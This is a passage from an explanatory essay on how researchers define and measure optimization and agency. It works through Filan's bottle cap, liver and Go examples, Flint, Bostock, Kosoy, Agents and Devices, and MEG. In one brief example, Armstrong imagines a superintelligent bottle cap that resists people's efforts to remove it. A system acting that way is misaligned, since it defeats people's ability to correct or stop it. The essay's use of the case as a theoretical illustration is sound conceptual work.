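Yudkowsky's figure of 0.75 looks high because the default already scores 0.5. The better outcome scores 1 bit and occurs half the time by chance.

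The same example shows that Garrabrant's measure lacks convex-linearity. Always getting the better outcome scores 1 bit, and leaving the default alone scores zero. If someone flips a fair coin to decide between the two, the result is the achieved distribution in the table. A convex-linear measure would score it 0.5 bits, the average of the two scores, but Garrabrant's measure scores it 0.19. We therefore can't calculate Garrabrant's measure by giving each outcome its own score and taking the average.

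The measure's scores for successive changes also don't sum to its score for the whole change. Raising the chance of the better outcome from ½ to ¾ scores 0.19 bits, and raising it from ¾ to 1, with ¾ as the new default, scores 0.42. The total is about 0.60 bits, but making the whole change at once scores 1. Scores for Altair's relative optimization do sum, as long as the default distribution stays the same. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered sequences of events the most interesting direction for further work, since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had required the information in independent events to add up. They also wondered whether the search was misguided, because a utility function may already measure what they were looking for.

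## Comparing a system with its absence

Comparing a room with and without its tidying robot was a way to measure optimization, and the same comparison can also define it. On this view, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system or with the system's parts rearranged at random.

Filan argued against definitions of this type in the 2018 bottle-cap post, citing proposals by Yudkowsky and the researcher Caspar Oesterheld as examples.

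### The bottle cap and the liver

A bottle keeps much more of its water with a cap than without one, because an open bottle slowly dries out, or spills if someone knocks it over. If an open bottle had a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being full after a year, a cap that kept it full would score about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, nearly as many as the robot. But the cap is only a rigid object, and the person who designed it did the optimizing. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations.

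Filan didn't find the cap example entirely convincing. Yudkowsky could exclude the cap because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any account of its goal. Filan was uncomfortable with this answer because a system that optimizes imperfectly should still count as an optimizer, even if we can easily predict its mistakes from its source code.

His other example is his own liver, which has no such simple description. Without it he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or its cells were in random order. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the absence test, the liver is therefore an excellent optimizer of his income, but it seems more accurate to say that it breaks down waste products, makes proteins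 and produces chemicals for digestion.

The liver is the stronger counterexample because we can't dismiss it as a simple object or a poor performer. Both examples show that passing the test isn't enough to make something an optimizer, since anything an outcome depends on can pass. Filan's income, for example, also depends on his heart and the oxygen in his office.

### The player and the master

Filan added an example of the opposite kind in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024). The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had used similar cases to argue against the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose Alice decides to shoot Bob, and does. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. Alice couldn't have done otherwise,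 but she still seems responsible, because the chip never did anything.

In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking through moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. Shin Jinseo, a Go master, is standing behind him unnoticed and will take over if Filan starts playing terrible moves, dies or vanishes. If Filan has a 70% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance, removing Filan makes his side more likely to win, so the absence test implies that he is optimizing to lose. A system can therefore be an optimizer without passing the test.

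Yudkowsky's measure gives very different scores here depending on the default distribution. If the default is what would happen without Filan, a win scores only about 0.01 bits. If the default is what would happen with random moves and no Shin, and random moves win one game in a million, a win scores about 20 bits. The second score is more sensible, but to calculate it we have to remove Shin's skill as well as Filan's, so we must already know who is optimizing.

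One reader replied that if Filan's goal were for his side to win, failing to let Shin play would be a shortcoming in his optimization. Perhaps his goal is to win by himself, or to have fun. The absence test gives the right answer for "win by himself", because he can't do that if he isn't there. But a goal that mentions the system makes the test too easy to pass. Even a bottle cap would pass if the goal were for the cap to keep the bottle full, because a missing cap can't do that.

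The reader recognized that almost any behavior would count as optimizing for something if we could choose the goal freely, and suggested allowing only simple goals. The reader also conceded that this approach has trouble with agents who are mistaken about their situation. For example, Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, so we can't infer from his failure to step aside whether he wants his side to win.

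A backup causes the same problem in Life. Suppose two identical eaters sit some distance apart along a glider's path, each positioned to absorb it. The first eater absorbs the glider, but if we delete that eater, the second one does so instead, and the board ends up free of gliders either way. Running a context with and without a pattern helped to distinguish an eater from a block near a stray cell, but when there is a backup, this comparison does not detect the first eater's contribution.

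### Considering the whole system

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint responded to the first two examples. The cap's target set is every arrangement in which the water is inside the bottle, and Flint takes the basin to be the same set, so nothing converges. The system also doesn't recover from disturbances, because a water molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint points out that the two objections are the same, because if stray molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target set.

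The reader at Johns Hopkins objected that Flint had chosen this basin arbitrarily. Her example was a sealed room containing a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but never out. All the water in the room would eventually collect in the bottle. If we drew the basin as Flint did, this system would fail his definition, although it converges.

No unpowered cap could work this way, because it would have to act as a Maxwell's demon without expending the energy required. However, Flint agreed in another exchange that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in a central area would be an optimizing system. The reader is therefore right that we have to find the basin by working out where the water goes. For an ordinary cap, this still gives Flint's answer.

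An ordinary cap does qualify for a less interesting target, its own shape. Another commenter noticed that the cap converges on this shape by springing back when someone squeezes it slightly.

In the liver example, Flint treats a person trying to make money and the economy around them as a single optimizing system, since the person can overcome many obstacles to earning. But Flint thinks the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing may have no answer, just as we can't say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A car won't run without its fuel pump either, but that doesn't make the pump the true source of the car's motion. Flint would rather ask only whether the whole system is an optimizing one, not what counts as an optimizer.

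Filan replied that the liver clearly is an optimizer, because it reliably performs various tasks and helps keep the body's internal conditions stable. His question had been whether it optimizes his income, and he answered that it doesn't. I think this reply is fair. We may not be able to say which part of a car is responsible for its motion, but we can say that the fuel pump delivers fuel and doesn't steer. Flint's approach avoids calling the liver an income optimizer only because it doesn't specify what any part of the system does.

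Flint does accept that some systems divide fairly clearly into an engine of optimization and an object. When a robot moves a vase, the system can usually cope with changes to the vase but not with damage to the robot's circuits. But this contrast doesn't reliably identify the engine. A commenter pointed out that a well-built AI might keep working after losing a server, yet we would still regard it as the engine. The contrast would also make the liver look like the engine of a person's earning, since a person can recover from losing some money but not from losing their liver.

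Flint's definition has a similar limitation in the Go example. Filan thinks it correctly classifies him as optimizing to win, at least against a weaker opponent. But the whole system includes Shin, and it would converge on a win even if Filan disappeared. We can conclude from the definition that the room is an optimizing system, but not that Filan is the one winning the game.

### Products of an optimizer

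One commenter on Filan's original post pointed out that the cap and the liver both came from powerful optimizers with relevant goals. A designer who wanted to keep water in bottles produced the cap, and natural selection produced the liver. Perhaps the absence test is correct, but identifies things "downstream" of an optimizer rather than optimizers themselves. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the bottle cap to draw a similar distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for.

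Filan agreed that this was important but thought the revised test would still let in too much. Without the Earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, so the crust would count as downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then added that the optimizer must be one of the causes of the thing being tested. This excludes the crust, which existed long before any hotel chain.

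Even with this addition, the test can misidentify the goal. Natural selection produced the liver by favoring ancestors who reproduced, and those ancestors had no bank accounts. Another commenter suggested asking how the liver affects income. It does so only by affecting health, so we should call it a health optimizer. By the same reasoning, though, it affects health only by affecting the blood, and we could continue until we had listed every chemical reaction in the liver. The commenter therefore wanted to penalize complicated descriptions, and accepted that the best stopping point might differ between people. "Health" might suit most of us, while a medical scientist might find "removes toxins from the blood" just as simple and more accurate.

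The revised test also doesn't define optimization, because we need to know what an optimizer is before we can identify its products. And some things pass the absence test by accident. A pebble lodged in the neck of a bottle may keep the water in as well as a cap does, but nobody put it there for that purpose.

### Success in more environments

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested comparing an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and is determined to stay on its bottle. The superintelligent cap would stay on even if people worked hard to remove it, while the ordinary cap stays on in far fewer situations. Armstrong proposed that this difference separates a genuine optimizer from an object that merely does its job.

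Armstrong linked the idea to *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, which discusses whether a thermostat can have beliefs about temperature. Armstrong argues there that the thermostat's internal variables don't track temperature well across environments in general. For example, if someone held a match under the sensor in a freezing room, it would register a high temperature.

Varying the environment helps with the other examples too. A person who lives on an inheritance doesn't need to be healthy to receive it, but their liver still cleans their blood. If we include enough situations in which income doesn't depend on health, the liver turns out to serve health rather than income. Filan would also beat similar opponents in rooms with no master behind him, so one unusual room wouldn't hide his skill.

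A commenter asked how Armstrong would count or weight the environments, since it is easy to think of tasks at which boulders outperform people under realistic conditions. For example, a boulder will stay in a field through storms, droughts and winters that would drive a person away. Armstrong's test therefore needs a way to choose environments, much as Krakovna and Kumar's definition needs a set of contexts.

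### Looking at how the system works

Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm that a system carries out. He regards gradient ascent, the uphill version of the method in the square-root program, as optimization because he can see that each step improves the quantity a little, without having to compare it with a world in which the program doesn't exist. Requiring small improvements at each step would miss Wentworth's program that solves for the minimum in one step, but Filan offered this criterion only as an illustration.

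Some readers doubted there was anything to find inside a system. One argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. Bubbles in boiling water appear, move toward lower pressure, grow, split, merge and vanish at the surface. Described from the outside, they resemble bacteria, but we understand how they work, so nobody mistakes them for agents. The commenter expected that we would stop seeing anything else as an agent once we understood it well enough.

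Filan's counterexample is the UCB algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Each time, it picks the option whose payoff could plausibly be the highest, given the results so far. Filan can understand how a machine running this algorithm works down to the physical level and can build another one, yet the machine still seems to him to be optimizing. This is persuasive because knowing how the algorithm works doesn't make it less effective at finding good options.

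Another commenter proposed a rough internal test. An optimizer should sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect its sensing to its actions so that its behavior tends to increase some quantity. The cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the blood but not to the bank balance. Bubbles are a borderline case because it's unclear whether they have the "option" of moving in another direction.

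This test handles the liver better than the absence test because it is based on what the liver responds to, whereas removing the liver only shows what depends on it. Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective.

### Holding one part fixed

Jonathan Bostock tried to turn the idea of a response into a measure that doesn't require imagining a system's absence. Absence is often ambiguous. If we remove a thermostat, the heater might switch off, run at full power or stay at its last setting, and each possibility gives a different comparison. Bostock also wanted the definition to work in a deterministic world and to apply to a system that acts only once.

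The first attempt leaves the thermostat in place and breaks only the connection between its setting and the room. In Bostock's example, a room is cold, warm or hot, and the thermostat is on high, low or off. At each step, "high" warms the room by one level if possible, "low" leaves it alone, and "off" cools it by one level if possible. Meanwhile the thermostat chooses its next setting from the room's present temperature: high if cold, low if warm, off if hot. Suppose the system is equally likely to start in any of these states:

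| Start | After one step |
|---|---|
| Cold, high | Warm, high |
| Warm, low | Warm, low |
| Hot, off | Warm, off |

The room is now certain to be warm, and the entropy of the whole system, including the setting, is 1.58 bits. For comparison, Bostock keeps the same probabilities for each temperature and each setting but makes the two independent. All nine combinations then start out equally likely, and after one step the entropy is 2.73 bits. The match between the setting and the temperature therefore lowers the entropy by about 1.1 bits.

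This scrambles the thermostat less than rearranging its atoms, which would leave a pile of scrap. But the score depends heavily on the starting probabilities. When Bostock instead started from all nine combinations and let the system run for one step before making the comparison, the score was zero. This thermostat always reacts one step late, so eight of the nine combinations lead to an endless cycle in which the room is hot, warm, cold, cold, warm and hot again. Even in the favorable case, the room is certain to be warm for only one step.

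Bostock's later measure avoids starting probabilities by examining a very small change to a single trajectory. We choose a part of the system, an earlier variable to disturb and a later variable to observe. After recording what the undisturbed system does, we go back, change the earlier variable slightly, and run the system forward twice. In one run the part can respond to the change. In the other it repeats exactly what it did in the recording. The score is

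−ln |*X*/*Y*|

Here *X* is the change in the later variable when the part responds, and *Y* is the change when the part is fixed, both taken as the initial disturbance shrinks toward zero. The score is positive if the response makes the change smaller, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the change larger. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the score is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

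If a thermostat heats or cools a room in proportion to the difference *u* between the room's temperature and the set point, then *u* changes at the rate −*ku*, where *k* measures how strongly the thermostat reacts. An initial difference *u* shrinks to *u*e^(−*kt*) after time *t*.

Suppose we warm the room by a small amount *d* at the start. If the thermostat responds, the room is only *d*e^(−*kt*) warmer than in the recording at time *t*. If the thermostat repeats its recorded heating and cooling, the room stays *d* warmer throughout. The ratio is e^(−*kt*), so the score is *kt* nats. With *k* at 0.1 per minute, the thermostat scores 2 nats after 20 minutes, having reduced a one-degree disturbance to about 0.14 degrees.

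The measure also separates the thermostat's contribution from the room's. Suppose the walls leak heat, so that disturbances fade at an additional rate *c* that doesn't depend on the thermostat. The change is then *d*e^(−(*k*+*c*)*t*) with the thermostat responding and *d*e^(−*ct*) with it fixed. The leak cancels out of the ratio, and the score is still *kt*.

Bostock's measure gives the right answer on the examples that the absence test gets wrong. If we take a drop of water out of a bottle, the cap does nothing differently, so it scores zero. Filan's liver also doesn't respond if we add a dollar to his bank account, so it scores zero for protecting his balance from that change.

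The comparison can also work when there is a backup. Imagine that a second thermostat takes over only when the room is at least three degrees from the set point, and that the room stays well within three degrees of it in the recording. A sufficiently small disturbance will never trigger the backup, even when we hold the first thermostat fixed, so the first thermostat still scores *kt*. Removing the first thermostat altogether, however, could let the room drift far enough to trigger the backup, as removing Filan brings in Shin.

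### Where the measure misbehaves

Real thermostats can't heat or cool without limit, so Bostock considered one that changes the temperature by at most one degree per unit of time, and reacts in proportion only within one degree of the set point. If the set point is 25 degrees, a room that starts at 40 cools at full power for the first ten time units, reaching 30. A slightly hotter room cools at the same rate, so the difference between them doesn't shrink, and the thermostat scores zero despite running at full power.

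From 30 degrees, the thermostat needs four time units to bring the room within a degree of the set point. It then reduces small differences for the remaining six time units, so its score at time ten is 6 nats. From 25.5 degrees, it scores 10 nats.

Bostock obtained a more intuitive result by considering all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees and adding up the proportion of each small difference that the thermostat removes. The numerical answer was 19.96. The exact answer is 20, because after ten time units the room that started at 5 degrees has reached 15 and the room that started at 45 has reached 35, so the thermostat has removed 20 of the 40 degrees between them. Halving the thermostat's maximum power halves the answer to 10, as it should. However, this version again requires choosing a range of starting points.

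Negative scores can occur even when a system is settling. Bostock tested the measure on the Lorenz system, three linked equations that began as a simplified model of moving air. Its variables, here called *a*, *b* and *c*, can settle or behave chaotically, depending on the equations' constants. Bostock found that *a* had a negative score for its effect on *b* when the constants made all three variables approach zero.

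Near zero, a disturbance to *b* fades to 0.7% of its original size after five time units if *a* is fixed. About 37% remains if *a* can respond, because *a* feeds part of the disturbance back into *b*, so *a* scores about −4 nats. Bostock regards this as a strength of the measure, and I agree, because a whole system can converge even though one of its parts slows it down.

When Bostock instead changed the starting value of *c*, the two runs for a time differed from the recording in opposite directions, which made the ratio negative. A negative number has no real logarithm, so the formula above takes the absolute value, but this ignores the direction of the error. A thermostat that turns an error of +1 degree into −0.5 then scores the same as one that leaves +0.5. The score also becomes infinite when an overshooting correction passes through zero, even though the error is about to reappear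 with the opposite sign.

With chaotic settings, small disturbances grow enormously whether or not *a* responds. The scores fluctuated wildly and were negative in most cases. Making the initial disturbance ten and then a hundred times smaller gave roughly the same scores, so the measure still seems to be well defined, but it is hard to interpret. The measure has a more basic problem in Life, where the smallest possible disturbance is one whole cell, so there is no sequence of ever smaller changes from which to calculate the score.

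The problem with the liver also returns if we choose a different disturbance. Suppose we slightly raise the level of a toxin in Filan's blood and observe his future income. If his liver responds, it clears the extra toxin and he keeps working. If it only repeats its recorded behavior, the toxin stays in his blood and he may earn a little less. Bostock's measure therefore gives the liver a positive score for protecting his income. The measure takes both the disturbance and the outcome as given, so we can't use it to determine whether the liver is optimizing for health or for money.

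## Deciding what a system is optimizing for

The liver's ambiguous goal is one case of a wider problem. We can declare whatever a system does to be its target, and the system then hits that target perfectly. *Defining optimization* calls these "trivial optimization targets". Similarly, any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The Dovetail group doesn't consider trivial targets a serious challenge, but it expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with them.

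### Thirty coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 30 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. That string is one of 2³⁰ equally likely strings, or about 1.07 billion, so if we rank it above all the others, it scores 30 bits of optimization power. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how we know that a mind didn't want exactly that string.

His answer is a version of Occam's razor under which the best explanation is the one that lets us describe events in the shortest message. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the rest of the message by more than the length of that statement. For the jumbled string, the goal is the string itself, and stating it takes 30 bits, the same number needed to send the string without mentioning a goal.

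Now suppose that 24 of the 30 flips are heads. There are 768,212 strings with at least 24 heads, and picking out one of them takes 19.55 bits. We also need 1 bit to say that the mind wants heads rather than tails, and 4.95 bits to say how many it can get, from 0 to 30. The total is 25.5 bits, so naming the goal saves 4.5 of the 30 bits needed to list the flips directly. Yudkowsky adds that we must also subtract the bits needed to suppose that there is a mind at all. He calls whatever remains an "epistemic profit".

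Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that no better description avoids mentioning optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it has the goal of landing heads shortens our description of the flips, but saying that it is biased toward heads shortens it just as much. Goals become useful when we can disturb a system so that its next steps are hard to predict but its final result isn't. If someone moves a building crew's lumber at night, we can't predict who will carry which plank back, but we can still predict the finished house.

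Filan objects that anyone who has a program's source code can calculate what it will do without mentioning a goal, so under this kind of definition the program would stop being an optimizer once they had read the code. Yudkowsky accepts that his condition concerns knowledge more than physics. He writes that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention what the human wants.

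We could avoid part of this problem by counting the source code toward the length of the message. Describing a strong Go program by its code would then take a long message, while "it plays to win" would be short. But for small systems, it would still be unclear which description to prefer. The update rule of the square-root program, for example, is hardly longer than the function it minimizes.

### Charging for complicated goals

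Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) states the problem for policies, which are rules for choosing an action given what has happened so far. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Kosoy's remedy is to subtract the complexity of the goal from the skill with which the system pursues it. For a utility function *U*, the score is

−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by *U*) − *K*(*U*)

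where *K*(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *U* in bits. On the jumbled coin flips, the trivial goal earns 30 bits and costs about 30, leaving nothing.

The result depends on how we draw the random policies. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices. If a random policy flips a coin for each choice, the trivial goal "do exactly what this program does" gets 10,000 bits, minus little more than 1,000 for its complexity, so it scores about 9,000. Kosoy instead draws random programs, with shorter ones more likely. The chance of drawing this program is then at least about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the trivial goal gets at most about 1,000 bits, and subtracting its complexity leaves at most about zero.

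*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure called "telos", which is the complexity of a system's behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that would produce it.

Such subtractions can go wrong if complexity means only program length. A short program could play perfect Go by checking every possible continuation, although no computer could finish the calculation. The difference in complexity between perfect play and the goal of winning would then be close to zero. Kosoy has proposed measuring complexity by a program's running time and memory use as well as its length.

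Armstrong and the researcher Sören Mindermann are more pessimistic about inferring goals from behavior. Someone who plays Go badly may want to win but reason poorly, or may want to make exactly those moves and reason flawlessly. Both explanations fit every move, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of goal and reasoning doesn't reliably select the sensible one. Kosoy disagrees. Under the subtraction, wanting exactly those moves scores nothing, because that goal is as complicated as the play it explains. Wanting to win can still get a positive score if the player does much better than most random programs. This handles the trivial goal well, but it assumes that we know what the player believes.

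A commenter under *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows why beliefs matter when deciding what a system is optimizing for. Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we look for a simple goal that her actions serve well, we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

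To avoid this, we have to consider other worlds in which Alice might have received the same evidence. In most of them the button does create paintings, so pressing it is a sensible way to get more. But we then have to assign probabilities to those worlds. If we use the same probabilities for everyone, people who started with different ones will look foolish. If we use Alice's own, we have to work out how she describes the world to herself, which the commenter considers the core problem.

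We could also tell Alice the truth and see whether she stops. This would help distinguish the two explanations, provided she believed us. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) treat attributing goals and beliefs as a single mathematical problem.

### Agents and devices

The "intentional stance" in that title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks we are justified in taking this stance when it helps us predict the system's behavior.

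Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by what it does in response to each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Let *D* be the probability that the device hypotheses, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and let *A* be the same for the agent hypotheses. If we consider the two kinds equally likely beforehand, then

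P(agent, given the actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

They tested the formula on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. Each device hypothesis was a table that gave a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion such tables. The agent hypotheses had only four goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of hypothesis allowed for occasional mistakes.

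The results below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the lower number is the better explanation:

| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| At random, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". The poor route took 66 steps instead of 36, but the agent hypotheses still scored higher because a device would have been unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

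The random movement shows a limit of the method. Guessing each of 100 moves at random, with four options each time, would score 138.63, which is better than either result. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it only compares the two kinds of explanation and doesn't measure how well either one fits the movement.

The answer also depends on which hypotheses are listed. The triangle that turned at walls could not count as an agent that wanted to avoid walls, because all four goals were balloons. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device hypotheses scored 64.49, agents that kept a single goal scored 92.14, and agents that could change goals scored 30.30, so allowing for a change of goal reversed the verdict.

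A complete list of hypotheses wouldn't settle whether a system is an agent or a device. If the devices include every possible program, weighted by length, then one of them is an interpreter that takes a goal and acts on it. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits for the interpreter, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs, as Kosoy does, but this penalty doesn't cover the planning in the agent hypotheses, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. They call the final probability subjective, which seems right because so many of these choices are up to the observer.

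### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues ask whether a system is an agent, while MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a particular goal helps predict its actions. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To predict from a goal, we need to know how well the system pursues it. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. When there is a single decision, this policy gives action *a* the probability

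*m*(*a*) = e^(*βu*(*a*)) / the sum of e^(*βu*) over all the actions

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected utility of the action and *β* is the level of competence. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* grows the best action becomes almost certain. We choose the *β* that predicts the system best and compare it with guessing among the *n* available actions:

MEG = the highest value, over all *β*, of the average of ln *m*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)

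When there are several decisions, we add up their contributions, and *u*(*a*) also takes later decisions into account.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, so the average of ln *m*(*a*) is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, as would one that always went away from it, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score instead.

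Doubling the utilities halves the best *β*, so the score stays the same. The score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can try many utility functions and take the highest score. But a utility function that rewarded exactly the actions taken would give any deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such trivial targets by choosing utility functions that depend only on variables other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative.

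They tested both versions on a simulated agent in a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while wind sometimes blows it toward a cliff along the top edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and each time measured a policy that was optimal for the reward they had set. In the right-hand column, a neural network searched for the utility function that gave the highest score:

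| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises slightly for the largest goals. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies would succeed. The score for the reward function found by search stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the search can find a function that rewards only those. With one goal square, this function scores slightly lower than the true reward, probably because the search can get stuck before finding the best function.

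In the four-square case, the highest-scoring goal is narrower than the one that produced the policy. Krakovna and Kumar's minimal properties have the same weakness. The narrower goal and the original one both fit what the agent does, so we would have to change something to tell them apart, for example by blocking the nearest squares to see whether the agent heads for the others. MEG doesn't include such tests, but MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding them in future work.

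### Agency relative to a frame

Each of these methods asks us to choose something before we start, such as a programming language, a list of devices or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take agency to be the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and adopt four conditions for it from earlier work. Each depends on a choice:

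- **A boundary.** A person using a stick to feel their way could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down isn't the source of its fall, but which part of a system causes an action depends on the variables in our causal model.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss these.
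- **Adapting to its inputs.** A program that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting requires a change in the program's rule.

Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. They describe their argument as philosophical. They don't formally define a frame, prove their conclusion, or give a rule for choosing between frames, although they suggest that predictive power might provide one.

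Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the argument shows only that we have to make them, not that they are all equally good. The speed of a train also depends on a reference frame, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Agency has no such rules yet. Kolmogorov complexity is a closer analogy, because changing the programming language changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That amount may hardly matter for a system as complicated as a person, but for a thermostat or an eater it could easily be larger than the difference we want to measure.

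Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Abel and colleagues, but an earlier exchange raised the same issue. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) denied that whether a system is an agent is ever an observer-independent fact. A commenter replied that the same is true of whether anything "is" anything. If so, frame-dependence gives no special reason to doubt that agents exist.

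Filan hopes for more than this, because he regards agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". Two proposals move in that direction. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes looking for agents by changing how part of the environment works and seeing whether the system changes its behavior in response. People who run the same experiment should get the same answer, but only if they have first agreed on the variables. MacDermott and colleagues show that an earlier algorithm of this type finds an agent in the mouse example if the diagram includes separate variables for how the mouse and its surroundings work. It finds none if those variables are left out, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

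*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) sorts systems by how they process information. Some respond directly to each input, some also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and some change their own rules as a result of what they have done. This avoids guessing at goals, but we can also describe a system that changes its rules as one that follows a fixed rule and stores the changeable ones in memory. In the Game of Life, the rule never changes, so everything a pattern could learn has to be in the arrangement of cells. To decide whether a pattern had changed its rules, we would first have to decide which cells contained them.

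### Constraints instead of goals

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished proposal, tries to do without goals. It starts with a set of constraints *C* on a system and considers every state that satisfies them. A function *τ* gives all the states that could follow from each state in one step, and *Φ* scores states by how desirable they are. The constraints are (*t*, *p*)-robust if

the lowest value of *Φ* among all the states possible after *t* steps is at least *p*

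In the simplest version, *Φ* is 1 inside a target region and 0 outside it. The constraints are then satisfied if every possible trajectory is in the region after *t* steps.

Suppose every cell within ten cells of a block in Life is constrained to be dead, while the rest of the board can contain anything. Effects spread by at most one cell per generation, so the block is certain to be there after ten generations. We can call the constraint robust for that long without asking whether the block wants to survive.

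Describing a system as constrained rather than optimized makes trivial targets much less of a problem. Saying that a rock is optimized to do exactly what it does seems to give it a purpose, while saying that it is constrained to do so is dull but harmless. The definition also makes the time limit explicit, so it can describe a house that will stand for a century and then decay, or even a rock that someone wants to keep its shape for only 100 milliseconds.

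The formula is weaker than the accompanying explanation, which describes keeping the system in the region for at least time *t*. The formula checks only the state after *t* steps, so a system could leave the region, return by step *t*, and still satisfy it. Requiring the score to be at least *p* at every step up to *t* would fix this.

More seriously, the test doesn't require convergence. The block passes by starting in the target region and staying there, and a bottle cap passes in the same way if the constraint is that the cap is on and the region is "water inside". *Robust Constraint* rejects Flint's definition as "way too lenient" because it includes a ball rolling downhill, but the ball also passes *Robust Constraint*'s own test if the constraint is that someone has released it inside the valley and *t* is long enough for it to settle. The proposal is meant as a foundation for a definition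 of optimization, so it would need further conditions to exclude such cases.

A planned second level would have another set of constraints act on the first. This might distinguish a cap from the person who screws it on, but the draft stops before working it out. We also have to choose the region and the time. We can say that the cap keeps the water in for a year, but without a goal we have no reason to single out that fact from everything else the cap keeps in place.

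## Changing the target, and what separates agents from other optimizing systems

A robot that carries a vase to one corner of a room will take it to another corner if someone changes a few numbers in the robot's memory. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target set without making it less robust. A ball in a valley isn't retargetable, because we would usually have to reshape the valley to make the ball settle somewhere else. Flint places a tree between the robot and the ball, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

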